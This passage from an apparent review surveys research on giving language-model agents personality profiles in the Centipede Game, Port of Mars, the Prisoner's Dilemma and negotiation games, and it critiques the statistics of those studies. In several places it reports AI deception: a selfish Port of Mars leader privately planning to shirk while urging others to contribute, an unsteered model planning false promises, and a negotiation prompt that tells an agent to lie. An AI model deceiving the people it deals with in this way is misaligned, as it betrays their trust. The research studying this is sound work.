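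The models tested were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, all with reasoning switched off. Without a profile, the models played very differently from one another and much more rigidly than people. GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma 4 and the smaller Qwen took at almost every step. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, whereas GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from step 3 onwards. Most models played almost the same way with both endings, although the ending changed human play a great deal.

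### Closer to people, but often no closer than a coin

The error was the average gap, over the six steps, between a model's probability of taking and the human probability. Profiles cut this error by an average of 36% in the fair-end game, where the mean fell from 0.46 to 0.28, and by 25% in the zero-end game, where it fell from 0.32 to 0.24. The best combinations of model and prompt had errors of about 0.1.

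An agent that flips a coin at every step is a baseline for these figures. In the zero-end game, it matched the human data more closely than every model except the larger Qwen and GPT-5.4 Mini, even after the models had received their profiles. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models beat it. People chose to take about 20% of the time in that game, so the coin flipper's error is roughly 0.3 at each step, only slightly worse than the models' average of 0.28.

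The coin does well because people's choices vary, and 50% is never very far from a middling probability. A model that always takes or always passes is often far off. Part of the improvement could therefore come from mixed choices alone. If some of the 56 profiles flip such a model's choice, the average moves towards the middle, and the error may shrink even if the wrong profiles flipped it.

A model can evidently resemble the average person's behavior without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the fair-end game and was one of the two models that did better than a coin flip in the other. Yet it passed the comprehension test from the human experiment less than 23% of the time, and it almost always failed a question about what one player receives when the other takes.

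Better evidence that the angle itself matters comes from how each profile changed the choices. Saponara, Abels and colleagues fitted a curve for each step, pooled over all the models, that gives the probability of taking as a function of the angle. The table shows its values at 8 and 37 degrees, two of the most common scores among the people:

| Step | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
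|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A higher angle makes taking less likely at every step except step 6 of the zero-end game. Passing at that step leaves both players with nothing, so a player who cares about the other should take. Random flips would not produce this pattern.

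The last step of the fair-end game is a stricter test, because no partner moves afterwards and B's choice depends only on B's preferences. If B takes, B gets 180 and A gets 60. If B passes, each gets 140. Passing is better for B only if B values A's points at more than half of its own. A consistent 8-degree player, whose weight is at most 0.41, should therefore always take, but the pooled models took only 54% of the time. At 37 degrees, most of the possible weights favour passing, but the models still took 33% of the time. The profile moved their choices in the right direction but did not reliably produce an individualist.

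These curves do not show whether the control is gradual. They are smooth by construction, and pooling eight models would blur any sudden switches that individual models made at different angles. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* found that stronger wording worked well for altruism but gave no graded control over risk-taking. In its lottery, the sum at which a model switched to the risky option stayed between 97 and 101 tokens at every strength of the instruction.

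It is also unclear which part of the prompt affected the model's behavior. The prompt contains the raw choices, the angle and the band's name, and a word like "prosocial" is itself a stance prompt. The researchers did not report a run with the angle alone, which would separate its effect from that of the band's name.

### A model's own score is a poor guide

Saponara, Abels and colleagues also gave the models the slider questions without any profile, to see whether a model's own SVO explained how it played by default. Across models, the average SVO angle was unrelated to how long the Centipede Game lasted.

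The scores were also unstable. They tended to be higher when a model had to predict a participant's choice than when it chose for itself, and that change alone moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. Reversing the order of the nine answers to each question, without changing the answers themselves, lowered the average angle. The angle fell for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano but rose for GPT-5.4.

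A preference for whichever answer comes first could produce such shifts. In the experiment's order, a player who always picks the first answer scores 30.5 degrees and counts as prosocial. With the order reversed, the same player scores 14.7 degrees and counts as individualistic. Random answers average about 22.6 degrees, almost exactly on the boundary between the two categories. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, a study of student volunteers, found that the slider was the most repeatable of three tests but sorted random answers unevenly. This unevenness matters much more for models than for people, who rarely answer at random.

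The slider measure was a poor test of the models' own preferences but worked fairly well for instructing them in what to prefer. Saponara, Abels and colleagues conclude that its value for simulation depends only on whether models can turn a described preference into matching moves, not on whether they have stable preferences. For somebody setting up an agent, a reassuring score on the slider measure is therefore no substitute for giving the agent a persona or watching it play.

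### Angles in a shared settlement

The Centipede Game has two players and at most six moves. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had already given SVO angles to players in Port of Mars, a game closer to a society, which social scientists designed to study collective risk. Five settlers share a base, and in each round they divide their time between maintaining it and collecting resources that earn them points. Some cards, called dirty cards, earn points but harm the base. If the base fails, everyone loses.

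One model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024, played all five settlers for nine rounds. Each settler's prompt described SVO and assigned it an angle of −15, 0, 15, 30 or 60 degrees. The −15-degree settler spent about 3 blocks of time per round on the base and played a dirty card at 60% of its opportunities, while the 60-degree settler spent about 7 blocks and played one at 20%. The selfish end of the scale scored higher, averaging 10 points to the other end's 4. In trades, settlers with low angles refused more offers and more often asked for more than they gave.

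Players at the extremes behaved as instructed, but among those in between, the use of dirty cards did not fall steadily as the angle rose. The angle is also ambiguous. Slumbers and colleagues define it on a full circle, where 60 degrees means valuing others' points at 1.73 times one's own. A player with that weight would score only 53 on the slider measure, which is in the prosocial band, whereas the 60 given in the prompt is in the altruistic band. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) assigns its altruistic leaders angles of up to 90 degrees, although no set of slider answers scores above 61.39.

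The base survived in 81% of games, far more often than in recent online games with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the prompt may not fully override the model's kindness, or that the regular meetings between players may have helped. Survival fell to 71% without meetings, so they explain some of the high survival rate. Groups whose angles started at −30 instead of −15 did worse on every measure, including average points, probably because the base collapsed more often.

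Selfish players could also use the meetings to mislead others. In some games Slumbers and colleagues made one player the leader. The leader with an angle of −15 degrees urged the others to put the base first, then wrote in its private plan that it would contribute as little as possible, although its persona didn't mention deceiving anyone. Survival was lowest under leaders with angles of 30 and 60 degrees. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders raised other players' contributions, whereas generous leaders were already giving nearly all they could.

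They did not compare their angles with human players of the same SVO, but they did compare four cultural outlooks, each described to the model in a sentence or two. People and models showed the same ranking of outlooks by how often dirty cards were played. In maintenance, people with different outlooks did not differ significantly, but models given these descriptions differed widely, with 13 to 17 blocks for the two individualist outlooks and 32 to 34 for the two communal ones.

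### Promises between traders

Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, prompted agents with one of two broad orientations instead of a specific angle. Agents were either proself, out for their own gain, or prosocial, out for mutual benefit. Groups of three agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, traded for ten rounds. Each agent received 15 units of its own resource per round. One unit was worth 1 alone, two different units together were worth 4 and three different units 9, so every agent had a reason to trade. In each round the agents negotiated and then delivered their goods simultaneously, and nothing forced them to deliver what they had promised.

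Proself agents broke more promises, mostly by sending too little, while prosocial agents usually sent exactly what they had agreed. On average, proself agents ended with resources worth 300.3 and prosocial agents with 343.0. An agent that never traded would have ended with 195, and full, equal trade would have given each agent 495. The proself groups therefore captured about 35% of the possible gain from trade and the prosocial groups about 49%.

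The gap is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which would give 15 totals per condition, with standard deviations of 108.8 for proself agents and 84.1 for prosocial ones. The difference of 43 is then only a little more than one standard error, and agents in the same group are not independent observations. The difference in kept promises is clearer in their data. Each group also contained only one kind of agent, so the comparison does not show how a proself agent would fare among prosocial ones. In Port of Mars, where the two kinds shared a base, the selfish player finished with the most points.

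## How do Big Five traits change cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

In experiments with language models, agreeableness changes cooperation far more than the other four Big Five traits do, but the evidence on people is less clear. Most of what the Big Five cover, such as tidiness, curiosity or sociability, has no obvious bearing on whether someone betrays a partner. Social value orientation is more closely related to choices in a game because it describes how someone divides money.

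### What the traits do in people

Kagel and McGee (2014), in *Personality and Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that more agreeable people were more likely to cooperate in the early rounds. The economist Eugenio Proto and his co-authors formed groups of players that differed in one trait but were otherwise very similar. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had significant but temporary effects on cooperation. Intelligence had a large and lasting effect, especially where players had to pass up a quick gain to avoid a later loss. These results suggest that agreeableness affects cooperation more in early rounds than in later ones.

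Loennqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz, in *It pays to pay* (2011), had 60 people play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money and another 60 play it hypothetically. Personality predicted choices only in the paid game, where low neuroticism and high openness predicted cooperation but agreeableness did not. Neuroticism worked through attitudes to risk, which makes sense because a player who cooperates risks the partner defecting. However, with 60 players a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of agreeableness.

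The result also goes against the pattern for social value orientation, which predicts choices better when nobody is paid. If the result holds, it complicates simulation, because models also play without pay.

### Giving a model its own scores

Sakai and colleagues began by measuring the traits that three OpenAI models reported for themselves on the 44-item questionnaire. These are the averages, with a human sample for comparison:

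| Trait (scale 1 to 5) | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

All three models score as more open, conscientious, agreeable and calm than the average person. Sakai and colleagues suspect this is because the training data favour socially desirable answers.

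Each model then played 100 games of ten rounds against each of five scripted opponents: a constant cooperator, a constant defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It completed the full set once with no personality in the prompt and once with its own scores. The January 2026 preprint of the study prints the full prompt, which includes a sentence describing each score as well as the number. For an agreeableness score between 3.5 and 4.5, the sentence is "You are generally cooperative and trusting, prioritizing harmony and others' well-being." All three models scored in that range, so all three received this sentence, along with an instruction to respond as somebody with these characteristics might. The game prompt also told them to collect as many points as possible in the long run.

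Cooperation rose in all three models, but against different opponents:

- GPT-3.5, the oldest, already cooperated fairly often with the constant defector and the random player, and the profile made it do so more. Its play against the other three opponents hardly changed, because it was cooperating with them nearly all the time anyway.
- GPT-4o was warier of the constant defector and the random player at first. The profile raised its cooperation with both, more so with the random player, and its earnings fell.
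- GPT-5 often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which earns 32 points against tit-for-tat instead of 30. With the profile, its cooperation with the constant cooperator, tit-for-tat and grim trigger approached 100%. Its cooperation with the random player rose modestly, and with the constant defector only slightly.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates against the constant defector loses 1 point per move and gives the defector 4 more. Against a random player, cooperating loses an average of 1.5 points a round. GPT-5 gave up less, mostly the 2 points it would have gained by defecting in the last round.

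Sakai and colleagues conclude that newer models can take on a cooperative personality without becoming easy to exploit. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models from one company, and the statistical tests compare each model only with itself. GPT-5 also played with its reasoning effort set to minimal. The researchers varied that setting for the questionnaire and average scores barely changed, but that result may not carry over to the game.

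The self-reported scores explain little about how the models play without a profile. Agreeableness was almost identical across the three models (4.24, 4.27 and 4.27), yet GPT-3.5 cooperated much more readily than GPT-4o or GPT-5 with an opponent that always defected.

### One trait at a time

When Sakai and colleagues set single traits to their extremes, setting agreeableness to 1 had by far the largest effect. Cooperation rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 fell to 0% against every opponent, and GPT-3.5 also cooperated less with every opponent.

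The sentence for an agreeableness score of 1 describes a player who is "highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational", much like the ruthless trader of earlier studies. It also did not make the models good at serving their own interests. Defecting in all ten rounds against tit-for-tat earns 14 points, while a self-interested player would cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth and earn 32. The persona made the models hostile even when this more than halved their score.

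Sakai and colleagues write that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour even under these manipulations, and they suggest safety training as a possible reason. This is hard to reconcile with their own result, because defecting ten times against a constant cooperator wins 50 to 0, the most exploitative outcome the game allows. They also argue that the models did not simply comply with the prompt, because they adjusted their moves to the opponent. That is a fair point about the agreeable profiles, but at agreeableness 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not adjust to any opponent.

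Raising agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect, partly because the models' own scores already had them described as "generally cooperative and trusting", and a 5 only changed "generally" to "highly". GPT-4o still became markedly more generous to the constant defector and the random player. In the preprint's smaller run, this profile gave it the lowest average payoff of all its personalities. GPT-5 also cooperated more, but lost less to these two opponents.

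The other traits had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. Low extraversion made GPT-3.5 cooperate less, and high extraversion made GPT-4o cooperate more with the constant defector. Low conscientiousness made GPT-3.5 cooperate less with the constant defector and GPT-4o cooperate more. The persona sentences for conscientiousness describe someone organised or spontaneous and never mention other people, so a model has to infer how a disciplined player would act. Such a player might keep cooperating with a partner to the end, or might stop losing points to a defector.

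Nearly every trait change had a statistically significant effect on GPT-5, including raising openness to 5. Its measured openness was 4.69, which already gets the top description, so if the published run used the preprint's prompt, the only change to the prompt was the score, from 4.7 to 5.0. With 100 games per opponent, a test can detect differences too small to matter, so statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a trait's effect.

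Sakai and colleagues got strong effects from agreeableness, probably because the sentence in their prompt names the behaviour. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, characters whose life stories only implied low agreeableness still split most of the time. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) similarly found that persona prompts made models describe themselves more consistently but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions more closely.

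### Steering a model towards a trait

Ong and colleagues used activation steering on Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter open model from 2024, and told the player nothing about its personality during the game. To find the vector for a trait, they made two versions of each neutral text, one starting with a sentence that said the model's personality was 100% of that trait and the other with a sentence that said 0%. At each layer, they recorded the difference in activations between the two versions and extracted the main direction of these differences across the texts. During play, they multiplied the vector by 3.5, a factor chosen to maximize the effect, and added it to 16 of the model's middle layers at every word it produced. The model also had to reason step by step before each move.

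In the first set of games, the steered model played ten rounds against a player that always cooperated, always defected, or defected at random with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The last two rows below come from later games, which added messages. All values are medians.

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered to high agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability: cooperates with the constant defector | 0.00 | 0.44 |
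| Forgiveness: cooperates when the random player returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation: defects after the random player defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lying to an altruistic partner | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lying to a selfish partner | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness reduced median unprovoked defection to zero against an opponent that always cooperated. Agreeableness had the largest effect on exploitability, forgiveness and retaliation. In the median game, the unsteered model always retaliated and never forgave.

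An exploitability of 0.44 means the player cooperates in about four rounds out of ten with a partner who always defects. At that rate, the player serves 38.8 years in prison and the partner serves 16.8. If both always defected, each would serve 30 years, so their combined time would be slightly longer.

### Messages, and two steered players

In the second set of games, the partner announced its move first, and the model knew that the partner could change its move after hearing the reply. Ong and colleagues scripted an altruistic partner, which always ends up making the move the model announced, and a selfish partner, which always defects.

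Against the altruistic partner, a model that promises to cooperate and then defects goes free, while one that keeps its promise serves a year. A sample of the unsteered model's reasoning contained a plan to make this false promise. High agreeableness lowered the median lying rate against this partner from 0.70 to zero, and conscientiousness lowered it to 0.10. Lying to the selfish partner gains nothing, because that partner defects whatever the model announces. The corresponding rates there were 0.10 and 0.20. The model lied about as much to one partner as to the other, which suggests that it was not working out when a lie would help.

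The model could be honest with the selfish partner in two ways. It could announce defection and defect, which brings three years in prison a round, or promise cooperation and cooperate, which brings five. Both count as honest in the lying rate. The sample reasoning from the model steered towards higher conscientiousness is closer to the second. The model resolved to keep cooperating "even if Prisoner B consistently defects" and called this the most beneficial strategy in the long run, which is false under these payoffs.

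In the third set both players were steered models. Two agreeable players served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered ones, partly because the unsteered pair did so badly. Two players who cooperate in every round serve 20 years in total over ten rounds, the least possible, so the unsteered pair must have served at least 50 of a possible 60. A model that cooperates more by default has less to gain. Ong and colleagues found a median cooperation rate of 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B in a preliminary test. Two players who each cooperated at random 70% of the time would serve about 36 years, and perfect cooperation could cut that by only 45%.

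Agreeable and conscientious players also did worst individually, measured by how much more time they served than their partners. Two agreeable players cannot both serve more than each other, so the extra time must come from games against players with other traits. A group of only agreeable agents does very well, but an outsider could easily exploit any of its members.

### Why one trait brings both

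Agreeableness describes how a person treats others, regardless of what the others have done. Someone who is trusting and puts other people's well-being first has the same reasons to cooperate with a cheat as with a friend. The benchmark *M3-BENCH* (2026) specifies that agreeable agents should cooperate and give more, forgive defections, and retaliate less. The same disposition therefore makes an agent forgiving toward a partner who returns to cooperating and exploitable by one who never does.

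An agreeable persona makes a model more likely to cooperate after a defection as well as after cooperation, whereas tit-for-tat makes cooperation depend on the partner's last move. Models often cooperate so much with cooperative partners that there is little room for an increase. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o already cooperated with them almost all the time, so added agreeableness could only show up as more cooperation with the constant defector and the random player.

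Some leniency is useful. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they go on punishing each other in turn, and a player who sometimes overlooks a defection can end the cycle. Too much leniency rewards constant defection. Suppose a player cooperates with a defector a fraction *b* of the time. Under Ong and colleagues' payoffs, the defector serves an average of 3(1 − *b*) years a round, against 1 year for mutual cooperation, so constant defection is better for the defector once *b* exceeds two thirds. Under Sakai and colleagues' payoffs, the defector earns an average of 1 + 4*b* points a round, against 3 for mutual cooperation, so the threshold is one half.

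When steered to be agreeable, Mistral-Nemo cooperated 44% of the time against the constant defector, so the defector served about 1.7 years a round, more than if it had cooperated. After a defection by the random player, the model cooperated 75% of the time. If it had been that lenient with the constant defector, the defector would have served only 0.75 years a round, less than a cooperative partner would have. So the steered model did respond to persistent cheating, but it was more lenient toward an opponent who sometimes cooperated.

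*NetworkGames* (2025) found the same trade-off using the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Llama 3.2 3B agents of each type played every other type for 20 rounds. "Feeling" types, a category that overlaps with agreeableness, cooperated more. Intuitive-Feeling agents did well with one another but kept cooperating with Intuitive-Thinking agents that exploited them.

### What one small model and one set of payoffs can show

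In Ong and colleagues' study, a vector built from only the name of a trait changed Mistral-Nemo's cooperation, forgiveness and honesty together, though the game prompt didn't mention personality. This supports a causal claim about that one model. Sakai and colleagues' results could come from a model obeying a sentence about being cooperative, but Ong and colleagues' results could not. The two studies used different methods, models and payoffs, but both found that agreeableness matters most and has a downside for the player. They disagree on conscientiousness, which made Mistral-Nemo cooperate more but had no consistent effect on OpenAI's models.

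The effect sizes carry over less well. The steering factor was chosen to maximise the effect, so the results don't show what a mild increase in agreeableness would do. The unsteered model also got its payoffs wrong. In the sample with the planned bluff, it expected to serve one year if the bluff worked, when it would serve none. The agreeable version thought misplaced trust would add one year to its sentence, when it would add at least two. Some of the agreeable version's exploitability may come from poor arithmetic, which a larger model would not share.

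Ong and colleagues tested only one set of payoffs and list this among their study's limits. Their finding might hold with payoffs less friendly to cooperation, but the limit is serious because even the direction of a persona's effect can depend on the payoffs. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves a Prisoner's Dilemma strategically unchanged, but in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, shrinking them to fractions reversed the persona's effect in Gemini and Claude. Both models then cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

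### Agents that remember and change

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had Big Five scores and could move around a shared space, cooperating or defecting with those near them. Agreeableness correlated with the cooperation rate at 0.55. It also correlated weakly with number of neighbours (0.21) and movement (−0.22), so agreeable agents tended to form stable clusters. The study takes this as support for the model's validity because people show similar tendencies. But traits predicted cooperation more strongly in the agents than they do in people. Agreeableness accounted for about 30% of the variation in the agents' cooperation, while social value orientation, the best predictor in people, accounts for about 9%.

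All these personalities stay fixed however the partner behaves. Earlier, Suzuki and Arita (2024) let personalities change across generations in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*. They treated short personality descriptions as genes and used a language model to turn each one into a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews this line of work, including a 2025 framework by Zeng and colleagues in which feedback from the environment gradually shifts an agent's personality.

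*Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025) argues that a fixed personality prompt is not enough for a game of many rounds, so it also gives each agent a memory of past moves and a step in which it reflects on them in character. By design, an agreeable agent that has suffered repeated defections should reflect on the broken trust and cooperate differently, while a neurotic one should grow more anxious. This would make an agreeable agent's cooperation depend on how its partner behaves, which the trait alone does not do. It would also make the agent less predictable, since after a few betrayals its owner would no longer know quite how agreeable it is.

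## Which personalities get better deals in negotiation?

A negotiated deal needs both sides to agree, whereas a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma can exploit an agreeable player without consent. If one side refuses every offer, both usually end with nothing, so a tough persona can do as badly as a soft one. Which trait earns more depends on how often talks fail and on whether the two sides want different things.

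### From adjectives to a price

In an early experiment, Huang and Hadfi (2024, *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*) gave language-model agents Big Five personality profiles and had them bargain. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*) reuse the method. For each of the five traits, their program randomly picks the high or low end, then one of three degrees, then three adjectives that psychologists link to that end. It puts "a bit" before each adjective for the weakest degree, "very" for the strongest and nothing for the middle one. A strongly agreeable buyer might be described as "very kind, very trusting, very considerate", with similar phrases for the other four traits.

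Each agent also gets a private target price for one of 161 items from a set of online classified listings. The two agents then take turns writing messages, each labeled as an offer, pondering, acceptance, breakdown or chit-chat. The talks end when an agent accepts, when they break down, or after 20 messages.

For one apartment, the seller's target is $2,550 and the buyer's is $1,530. Takenami and colleagues assume that each side would move at most 70% of the way to the other's target, so the seller's limit is $1,836 and the buyer's is $2,244. An agent's utility is 0 at its limit and 1 at its target. A price of $2,150 gives the seller 0.44 and the buyer 0.13. A price of $2,450 gives the seller 0.86 and the buyer −0.29. The two utilities always add up to 0.57, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

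A negative figure means that the buyer paid more than its limit. This could easily happen because the agents did not know their limits, and GPT-4o buyers facing GPT-4o sellers averaged −0.04. Such results are weak evidence of whether a persona would respect a limit that its owner had set.

Takenami and colleagues mainly studied anchoring, the pull of a high opening price on the final one. Telling GPT-4o sellers to open high raised their average utility from 0.61 to 0.98. The buyer's personality had no detectable effect on how much it lost to anchoring, and in six models no trait's correlation with the loss was stronger than 0.10. The measure is noisy, though, which could hide a modest effect. For a stool with targets of $15 and $13, a one-dollar change in price changes utility by about 0.7. Changing the model had a clearer effect. When the GPT-4o seller was not told to open high, buyers using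 o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had an average utility of 0.21, compared with −0.04 for GPT-4o buyers.

Other studies replace prices with points and give each agent a private table of how many points every possible term is worth to it. In both designs, researchers measure the deal rate, the agent's own points and the pair's joint points.

### The same two deals under different point tables

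Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, had a job candidate and a hiring manager negotiate a salary and a starting date. The salary runs from $100,000 to $120,000 in five steps, and each step up gives the candidate 1,500 points and takes 1,500 from the manager. The date runs from June 1 to August 1, also in five steps, and each step later gives the manager 600 points.

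The two versions of the game differ only in what the date is worth to the candidate. In the first, the candidate loses 600 points for each later step, the same amount the manager gains, while in the second the candidate loses only 200. The table compares two possible deals under both versions.

| Deal | Version 1: candidate | Version 1: manager | Version 2: candidate | Version 2: manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
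| June 1, $110,000 | 5,400 | 3,000 | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| August 1, $115,000 | 4,500 | 3,900 | 4,500 | 3,900 |

In version 1, every deal is worth 8,400 points in total. Moving from the first deal to the second takes 900 points from the candidate and gives them to the manager. Negotiation researchers call this a distributive bargain. As long as the two sides reach an agreement, the only way to earn more is to concede less, which favours a stubborn or assertive agent.

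In version 2, the same move gives the candidate 700 points more and the manager 900 more. The candidate gives up the date, which matters little to them, in return for salary. Researchers call this kind of trade log-rolling, and they call a bargain that allows it integrative. To find the trade, the two sides must learn what the other cares about, but the prompts forbid them to reveal their points. An agent that asks about priorities and gives way on minor issues has an advantage, and agreeable people tend to do both.

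Giving way on everything does not help the candidate, even in version 2. A candidate who accepts August 1 and $105,000 gets 1,500 points and leaves the manager 6,900. The joint total is still 8,400, the highest possible, so this candidate would look like an excellent negotiator if judged on joint points alone.

Studies of people fit this distinction. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite an experiment by Barry and Friedman in which agreeableness and extraversion hurt people in distributive bargaining but not in integrative bargaining. Huang and Hadfi summarize the human evidence more simply, saying that agreeableness generally goes with good outcomes and neuroticism with worse ones. Their agents' traits affected both negotiating behaviour and outcomes, broadly in line with human studies. Some of their bargaining dialogues also contained deceitful and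 compromising behaviour, though the prompts described temperament and did not name a tactic, unlike the prompts for the cunning and desperate characters in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025).

### Agreeable candidates and the deals they sign

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-S4*, a platform for simulated conversations, used the fixed-sum version of the hiring game. One model played the manager, and the simulated candidates were high or low in agreeableness and either extraverted or introverted:

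| Candidate | Deals closed | Average points, out of 8,400 |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 95% | 5,227.5 |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 4,180 |
| Extraverted | 60% | 4,802.5 |
| Introverted | 60% | 4,477.5 |

Disagreeable candidates never closed a deal. Similarly, models that Sakai and colleagues set to the lowest agreeableness defected against everyone, even when this more than halved their score. Both personas refused to cooperate, although they should have been good at looking after their own interests.

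The points are harder to trust. The disagreeable candidates never signed a deal, so they should have scored zero, but they averaged 4,180 points, almost exactly half of the total. Perhaps the scoring credited the last offer or treated a failed negotiation as an even split, but Zhou and colleagues do not explain it. The deal rates are also inconsistent if the two traits were crossed evenly, because the first two rows imply that 47.5% of all candidates closed a deal and the last two imply 60%. The table is decent evidence that a disagreeable persona blocks agreement, but weak evidence about how much either persona earns.

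Cohen and colleagues used the same platform, with GPT-4o playing both sides of 2,000 simulated conversations in five scenarios. In their results, agreeableness lowered the candidate's points in both versions of the game. In their discussion, however, they write that it improved outcomes and conversation quality in the version with room for trade and hurt only in the fixed-sum one. Either way, the fixed-sum version used the same point table as Zhou and colleagues, so the structure of the bargain cannot explain why the two studies disagree about agreeableness there.

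The studies may disagree partly because they treat failed talks differently. Cohen and colleagues define points as how well each side did out of the agreement, so a persona gains less from simply reaching one. An agreeable candidate who signs nearly everything may well get worse terms, on average, than a disagreeable candidate who signs only good offers.

The manager's character may also matter. Cohen and colleagues described it along five dimensions, including warmth and adaptability, with at most one of the five low in each setting. A disagreeable candidate therefore nearly always met a manager that was friendly, flexible or both, and holding out should work best against such an opponent. Cohen and colleagues also told both sides that they had an equally good alternative, so they would lose mainly time by walking away. A less accommodating manager, or a candidate with no other offer, could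 reverse the result.

The same study had 290 people play the candidate or customer against AI agents with the same settings. Among these people, agreeableness had only minor effects, while extraversion moderately raised their points. But only 25 of the 290 scored low on agreeableness, and only nine of those were in the hiring scenarios, where even a large effect would be hard to detect. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) also found that scores in simulated disputes varied with personality in models but not in people.

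### Why agreeable agents can earn the most and still lose

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, ran 1,500 simulated negotiations between agents with Big Five personalities, some over a single issue and some over several. When there were more issues and the two sides valued them differently, agents agreed more often and aggressive negotiators gained less. We would expect this from the hiring example, since more deals suit both sides and there is less to gain by refusing to compromise.

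Noh and Chang also warn that agents can exploit agreeable opponents. An agreeable agent may still earn more on average than a tough one, because an average depends on whom an agent meets. Suppose that two agreeable agents split 8,400 points evenly, a tough agent takes 5,700 from an agreeable one, and two tough agents never agree:

| | Meets an agreeable agent | Meets a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
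| **Agreeable agent gets** | 4,200 | 2,700 |
| **Tough agent gets** | 5,700 | 0 |

With invented point values, agreeable agents average 3,450 points and tough ones 2,850 in a group with equal numbers of each, even though a tough agent outscores an agreeable one whenever they meet. If fewer than about 36% are tough, the tough agents score higher because they rarely meet each other. The same pattern holds whenever tough agents do well against agreeable ones and badly against each other.

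A study can find that agreeableness helps or hurts a negotiator, depending on which opponents it uses. The deal rate is likely to matter a lot for a buyer's agent that will meet thousands of unknown sellers. An agent that will negotiate repeatedly with a supplier known to be accommodating can probably push for better terms.

### Warmth and dominance in a competition of prompts

The largest test, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), recruited 253 participants from more than 50 countries. Each tried to write winning instructions for a negotiating agent and could test them on practice cases before submitting a final version. The agents then met in a round robin of about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario, the sale of a chair, was distributive. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so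 the two sides could make trades across them. All agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, because it had followed instructions more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests.

Participants did not have to choose a personality, so Vaccaro and colleagues inferred one afterwards by having GPT-4.5 score how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One researcher rated a subset by hand as a check. Warmth meant friendliness, sympathy and understanding the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on one's own interests.

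A prompt can score high on both warmth and dominance. "Therapist 2.0", which tells the agent to build rapport above all, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which tells the agent to lie and manipulate to win, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. An agent with a warm prompt can still bargain hard. "Mr. Nice Guy" (95 for warmth, 25 for dominance) has its agent thank the seller of a table in about every other message, offer to build them a website, and then propose to pay $0.

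Vaccaro and colleagues fitted regressions with warmth and dominance as the only predictors. The table shows the results these regressions predict for an agent that scores 0 on both scales, and for agents that score 100 on one and 0 on the other. An asterisk marks a figure that does not differ significantly from the one in the first column.

| Outcome | 0 on both | Warmth 100 | Dominance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
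| Deal rate, chair sale | 55% | 73% | 55%* |
| Deal rate, several issues | 57% | 73% | 58%* |
| Value claimed, chair sale, all talks | 20.4 | 25.3* | 25.5* |
| Value claimed, chair sale, deals only | 37.0 | 33.5* | 43.7* |
| Own points, several issues, all talks | 1,199 | 1,458 | 1,228* |
| Own points, several issues, deals only | 1,804 | 1,744 | 1,845 |
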